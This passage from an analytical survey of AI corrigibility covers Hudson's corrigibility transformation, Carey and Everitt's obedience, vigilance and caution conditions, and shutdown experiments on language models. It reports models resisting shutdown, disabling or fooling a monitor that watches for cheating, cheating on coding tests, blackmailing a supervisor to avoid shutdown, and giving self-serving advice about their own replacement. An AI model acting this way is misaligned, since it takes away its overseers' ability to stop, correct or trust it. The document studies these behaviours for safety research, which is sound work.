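The agent tries to maximise only this immediate payment, but the prediction inside it can look far ahead. Suppose a robot in a grid earns 32 for reaching a target, and a reward loses 5% of its value with each move. The direct route takes 10 moves but crosses a tile that requests shutdown 90% of the time. A 14-move detour includes a button that disables the tile. With a bonus of 8, the choices are worth:

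| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the robot takes the direct route and refuses to stop. If its designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour and disables the tile. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Because the robot can refuse shutdown without penalty, it gains nothing from the detour, and the bonus gives it a reason to accept shutdown rather than refuse.

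Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were certain to survive every update. His main theorem is that the transformation produces such a goal from any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. Until someone requests an update, the transformed agent also does as well by the original goal as the original agent would. This comparison assumes that the same actions have the same results whichever goal the agent holds. When this assumption fails in practice, Hudson expects the difference to favour the transformed agent, because people are more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct.

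The method avoids the coin problem that made the 2015 version of utility indifference fail. An arm that presses the shutdown button after tails has no value here, because the prediction assumes the agent refuses the shutdown and gets the tails result anyway.

It doesn't solve the building-site problem, though. If including a stop command lowers the predicted value from 100 to 99, the transformed agent leaves it out, because the prediction assumes it will never stop. Hudson's extension adds a large penalty for creating agents that won't accept updates, but it needs a list of the actions that create them. Creating the machinery on the building site would have to be on that list.

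The agent won't go out of its way to break the update channel, but Hudson notes that it has no reason to avoid breaking it if doing so takes no effort. By the same logic, the agent will take an action that cuts the channel if that action serves the original goal slightly better. Designers also have to give the agent a working way to refuse them, which they may regret if training goes wrong.

#### What the experiments found

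Hudson trained small neural networks in a grid like the one above, with a second shutdown tile that the agent could disable. In 64 training runs with both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown from the official tile 89% of the time, close to the 90% rate of shutdown requests from that tile. An agent with ordinary rewards accepted 6% of the time. An agent that couldn't refuse never accepted a shutdown from that tile, and in 62.5% of runs it pressed the button that disabled the tile.

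Another experiment tested changes of goal. An agent collected ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it collect only ripe fruit. In a grid with plenty of fruit, the transformed agent accepted 98% of updates. An agent given a large reward for being updated accepted 96%, but it sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside it to look for supervised fruit.

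In the last experiment, three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) had to write code for tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The figures are averages over the three models.

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told how to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
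|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before but almost stopped protecting themselves from being caught. This is the intended effect of the transformation, which makes a bad goal correctable without improving it. But the models received the transformed goal only as an instruction in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that training would instil it. Hudson's three conditions also didn't include a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well.

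Hudson also warns that an agent that accepts updates can be turned to serve private interests, so it matters who controls the update channel.

### Applying Carey and Everitt's three conditions

None of these models reproduces Carey and Everitt's test exactly, but their definitions still imply verdicts. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the definitions, and the rest come from the papers.

| Agent | Obedient | Human vigilant | Cautious |
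|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal assistant in the File Deletion Game | No* | Depends on whether she can see legacy code start to run* | Yes* |
| The two advertising agents | No* | No* | Yes if shutdown stops both campaigns; uncertain if it stops only one* |
| Nayebi's agent, in one round | Yes | Assumed | Assumed |
| Hudson's transformed agent | Accepts updates that reach it, but may leave helpers without a stop command* | Left to the original goal | Left to the original goal |

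The optimal file-deleting assistant is disobedient because it runs legacy code regardless of what the human wants. If the human knows only her version number, the assistant's plan is worth 1.5 to her on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she has no reason to ask for shutdown and counts as vigilant. If she can see the code start without her approval, she can infer that it is legacy code. On version 2.0 she should then stop it, but she has no chance to in this game.

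An assistant that always waits meets all three conditions and has an average payoff of 1. Obedience lowers the payoff by 0.75 in this game, unless the assistant can also tell the human which code it has written. Carey and Everitt's framework can represent the private information, but it would need to treat the human's request as a decision instead of a fixed function, because her best rule depends on what the assistant means by waiting.

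The advertising manager fails the vigilance condition even when both agents wait. She would approve a single campaign about 27% of the time even if it would lose 1. An agent can therefore be corrigible in Agrawal and colleagues' sense without being shutdown instructable. Caution is harder to judge, because Carey and Everitt's model has only one shutdown event. If the manager stops only the first campaign, the second gets the whole budget and may lose money. An extended model would need a separate shutdown event for each agent and would have to account for what happens when people stop only some of them.

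Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's theorem directly. He proves obedience, assumes a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown, and concludes that the human benefits. He also shows why these assumptions matter, using the example of a human who approves everything. If the action is worth −2 to her and shutdown is worth −1, his agent obeys perfectly and she still gets −2.

Truthfulness helps the human to be vigilant but doesn't guarantee it. Among true, low-impact messages, the agent picks the one that best serves its task. If its designers described the task wrongly, that message may be the one most likely to win approval for a harmful plan. Nayebi expects the low-impact component to block truths that mislead people into irreversible outcomes, but reversible harms would still be possible.

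Hudson's agent would fail Example 25, as the indifferent agents do. The small benefit from manipulation raises the agent's predicted value, so it manipulates its operators and then accepts every request they still make.

To represent changes of goal, Carey and Everitt's framework would need more than two possible requests, such as "stop", "continue" and "pursue this goal instead". Obedience is easy to extend, since the agent should adopt whichever goal people send. Vigilance becomes much more demanding. People deciding whether to stop an agent compare its current plan with what would happen without the agent. If they are considering a new goal, they also have to predict what the agent would do with it, and the agent itself may be their best source for that prediction.

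## What shutdown experiments on language models measure

Carey and Everitt chose a behavioural definition partly because evaluators could test it without examining the agent's internals. Language models are a good test of that claim, since nobody can write down their goals but anyone can tell them to stop and observe the response. Most shutdown experiments concern obedience, the condition that the system shuts down when someone requests it. The measured rate of obedience depends on what the evaluator counts as a request and as stopping.

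### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the best-known experiment in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time. Partway through, the researchers showed each model a notice that fetching the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

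Clearer instructions lowered these rates unevenly. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions added that the models should allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

This experiment records whether the system keeps running, so it covers more of Carey and Everitt's chain than a test of what a model says it would do. But the notice in the first version may not be a request to shut down. It could just describe what will happen next, in which case the user's only instruction is to solve the problems, and a model that carries on hasn't refused anything. The versions that tell the model to comply are therefore better evidence about obedience than the 88% to 95% figures.

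Thorstad objects that the experiment used a single task, that the task involved no significant harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. They matter less for obedience, which requires a system to stop whether or not much is at stake. A model that resists 72% of the time after its user has told it to comply is disobedient in that setting, regardless of how the other twelve behave.

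In February 2026, Palisade Research, the nonprofit that ran the maths experiment, announced a similar result for a robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it.

### Disobedience or misunderstanding

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, rebuilt the maths task at Google DeepMind and varied the instructions. They scored it more strictly than Palisade had, counting a model as non-compliant unless it immediately took the step that triggered shutdown, even if it complied a moment later. Each figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from 1,000 trials.

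| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The user says nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says to allow shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| The user also says that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The user adds that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The user says nothing about shutdown, and the notice arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

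OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in samples of 500. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models had received two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which one mattered more.

Gemini's written reasoning partly supports this. It included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge in 33% of non-compliant trials in the first condition and 89% in the second. Only 16% of trials were non-compliant in the second condition, so non-compliant trials without this speculation made up about 2% of all trials. In the first condition they made up about 62%, so suspicion of a puzzle can't be the whole explanation there.

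A reader objected that the instructions weren't very ambiguous, since someone taking a maths quiz who was told to let a visitor take their pen wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, most players will assume the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game.

Ambiguous instructions make the result hard to interpret. A model may carry on with the problems because it misreads the notice as a puzzle, because it understands the notice but puts the task first, or because it prefers to keep running for its own sake. Clarifying the instructions doesn't fully separate these explanations. A model that put the task first will also stop once it is told that shutdown has priority, and so will a model with only a weak preference for running. The 100% figures rule out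 only a preference strong enough to override a clear instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and say their results leave room for a mild preference for self-preservation.

The experiment can't establish Thorstad's further conclusion that models comply when they know the reason for the request, such as their replacement by a more capable system. Compliance was already 100% before the user mentioned replacement, which the investigators added to raise the stakes.

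The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* asked whether models would resist being turned off so that they could keep pursuing their goals. Evidence against a survival drive doesn't contradict that possibility. The teams did get different results from clearer prompts, since Palisade's clearer prompts didn't eliminate resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their version of the task and found them less effective than their own, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

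The discussion under their post was mainly about whether resisting shutdown to finish a task is reassuring. One critic said this resistance is exactly what to expect from the instrumental convergence argument, which doesn't require a survival instinct. One of the investigators replied that a goal the user supplies in a prompt is much easier to control than one a model keeps across conversations, because the user can add that shutdown comes first. The critic doubted that anyone could list every such exception in advance. That doubt seems right for agents that work unsupervised, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda also warn that unclear instructions can cause accidents.

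Carey and Everitt's definition avoids the dispute because it doesn't depend on why a system keeps running. Under it, a model that misunderstands a shutdown request and keeps running is disobedient. This makes obedience easier to score, but it groups misunderstanding with opposition, even though better wording might fix only the misunderstanding.

### Requests inserted into recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings of agents doing ordinary work into shutdown tests. It cuts each recording off at a sampled point, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, defer, refuse, or first check a cryptographic signature that shows whether the request comes from a trusted operator.

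The experiment used 50 recordings from each of three sources, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (sessions with real developers). Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten sampled points in each recording made 63,000 planned tests. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of replies classified as non-compliant.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Replies that registered a stop on Terminal-Bench 2 |
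|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 |

The test closely resembles the intervention do(H=0) in the definition of obedience. The controller inserts a request regardless of what the agent has been doing, so the test includes requests that no operator would have made at that moment. The chatbot described earlier, which watched its users' faces and ignored the stop button, would fail this test.

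The last column shows how much the failure rate depends on scoring. Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench is 11.7%, but it registered a stop in only 73.9% of replies. Most of the other replies contained neither a decision nor any work on the task, and Biyani and colleagues count these separately. Obedience requires the system to shut down, so a strict evaluator might put Qwen's failure rate at 26%, and Fable 5's at 6% instead of zero. The right figure depends on whether the software around the model ends the session after an empty reply or prompts the model for another step, which keeps the system running.

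Biyani and colleagues also block the models' commands and record only their replies. In Carey and Everitt's terms, they observe the agent's second decision, D2, but not the shutdown itself, S. An agent would therefore pass if it replied "stop" while a helper it had started kept working.

A single rate also hides large differences between situations. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that cited a production emergency and 2.3% of those that cited a cancelled task. Its failure rate fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the recordings to 2.9% in the last, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1% over the same range.

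#### Who sent the request?

The signature check removes doubt about whether a request is genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed that it was. Such replies made up about 0.8% of all replies on SWE-chat, 0.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.2% on SWE-bench. These rates are better evidence of disobedience than the overall non-compliance rates, since the model had no good reason to doubt the sender. On Terminal-Bench, suspicion of the request was the most common stated reason for carrying on, at 38.6% of non-compliant replies. Most of these suspicious replies came from Qwen, and few of them followed a signature check.

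When the models had no trusted operator and no way to check a signature, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from 0% to 23%, while DeepSeek's fell from 8.5% to 6.7%. Biyani and colleagues then hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. Models should ignore requests that arrive this way, but Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

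Obedience never penalises stopping, so it doesn't penalise these unauthorised stops. It also assumes that the model can recognise the human's request, H. A language model receives requests as text among other text, so an evaluator who doesn't specify which text counts as H may reward the model for obeying strangers.

#### Rare failures and recognisable tests

Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to a stop token, a piece of output that ends its work. If that probability is 99.9%, an evaluator can see the one-in-a-thousand risk immediately, instead of running about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of observing a failure. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and its result applies only to the prompt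 tested.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. On SWE-chat, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown request to 0.79 with it, close to the 0.81 given to transcripts from real use. Both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. Recorded conversations therefore seem to make better tests, although these estimates come from outside models, and the models under test may detect different cues. More broadly, Palisade Research wrote in its 2025 fundraising statement that behavioural experiments mostly show that a model *can* act in some way, and give less evidence about when it will or why.

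### Experiments that come closer to vigilance

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulates its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score. Vigilance is the condition that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, so a test of vigilance has to let the model influence whether the human makes that request.

In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to a passage from Anthropic's report that a reader quoted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and faced only replacement. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a wish to survive,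 from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

The condition that the blackmail violates depends on whether the threat is real. If the threat is a bluff and shutting the model down would be better, a supervisor who backs down isn't vigilant. If shutdown would expose him, he may be right to leave the model running, which would make him vigilant. In that case, the model fails on caution if the harm from exposure makes the expected result of shutdown negative, as with the payroll agent that encrypted the company's records.

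The coding experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* also lets models affect whether they are stopped, because a monitor shuts them down if it detects an intention to cheat. The monitor caught nearly all the cheating, even though some models tried to disguise their reasoning. Under a behavioural definition, disabling the monitor harms its ability to detect cheating, but a failed disguise does not. The test in which DReST-trained models could give something up to influence when they were shut down has a similar structure, and neither experiment requires a person to decide anything.

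Other work tests whether a model tries to influence someone. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a judge reads a model's reply to a message about its own shutdown and decides whether the reply resists. Pleading, bargaining, playing on the user's guilt, asking for a backup copy and stating a wish to avoid shutdown all count as resistance. A model that said it would rather continue would count as resisting even if it then obeyed at once. This test is closer to the 2015 ban on attempts to manipulate than to Carey and Everitt's conditions, because the judge doesn't measure whether the reply changes anyone's mind.

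#### Advice about one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the advice an overseer might rely on. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a candidate system scores slightly higher on average than the one already deployed. In each scenario, a model recommends whether to keep or replace the deployed system, once in the role of that system and once in the role of the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed system when in its role, but replacing it when in the candidate's.

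Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a fast version of Grok 4 had the highest, at 77.7%. Models in the deployed role often cited switching costs that they dismissed when in the candidate role.

These rates overstate the danger to an overseer. Models reverse themselves most when the candidate's advantage is small, and in about half the scenarios that advantage is under two percentage points. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as neutral outsiders. At small margins, the neutral version of one model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly preferred to keep the old system, as the deployed version did. An overseer who followed the deployed model's advice in those cases would lose little. To decide how vigilant to be, an overseer needs to know how often the deployed model advises against a replacement that the neutral version recommends.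 Such cases seem to occur, because the deployed versions of the most biased models agreed only weakly with the neutral ones, or tended to disagree.

In a harder variant, the deployed system was a known security risk that was more likely to write malicious or vulnerable code. The reversal rate across six models was still between 31% and 78%.

The misunderstanding problem also applies here, because a model that argues for whichever system it has been told to represent may only be playing its assigned role. An explicit instruction to accept replacement cut the rate from 76.6% to 32.1% in one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in a version that reasons at length first. A low rate can also be misleading. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. An overseer who followed this advice could count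 as vigilant, because vigilance allows unnecessary shutdowns, but would not learn from it which system was better.

### What tests of vigilance and caution would need

To test vigilance, an experimenter needs people who can stop the agent and payoffs that determine when they should stop it. Suppose a participant earns £1 if a good plan continues, loses £3 if a harmful one continues, and gets nothing for stopping a plan. Some participants read the agent's account of each plan, while others read the same facts in neutral wording. If the first group lets 30% of recognisably harmful plans continue and the second only 10%, the agent's account has made people less vigilant.

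An agent can hide which plans are harmful and still leave people vigilant by Carey and Everitt's formula, as long as the plans are good on average. Counting lapses in vigilance would miss this, so the experimenter also has to record what each participant knew and report average payoffs. Checking the agent's statements for accuracy, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes, wouldn't catch the omission if everything the agent said was true.

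Caution has to be measured differently, by the state a shutdown leaves people in. An evaluator could let a coding agent work on a real copy of a project, stop it at sampled points and score the result, counting the project's original state as zero. *ShutdownMod* already samples the stopping points, but it blocks the commands whose effects would matter. Suppose eight stops in ten leave useful work, scored 1, and the other two leave a half-converted database, scored −10. The average is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is below zero, so the agent isn't cautious. If it converted a separate copy and switched over only at the end, an early stop would leave the original database intact.

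Measuring caution would also help to interpret some apparent disobedience. In one *ShutdownMod* trial, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then put off shutting down, because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Biyani and colleagues count this as non-compliance, which is reasonable if stopping at once would only have lost the fix. If stopping would have left the user's software broken, a short delay might be part of what Carey and Everitt call responsibly returning control. An evaluator can't tell which was the case from the reply alone, and would have to stop the agent at that point and inspect the software.
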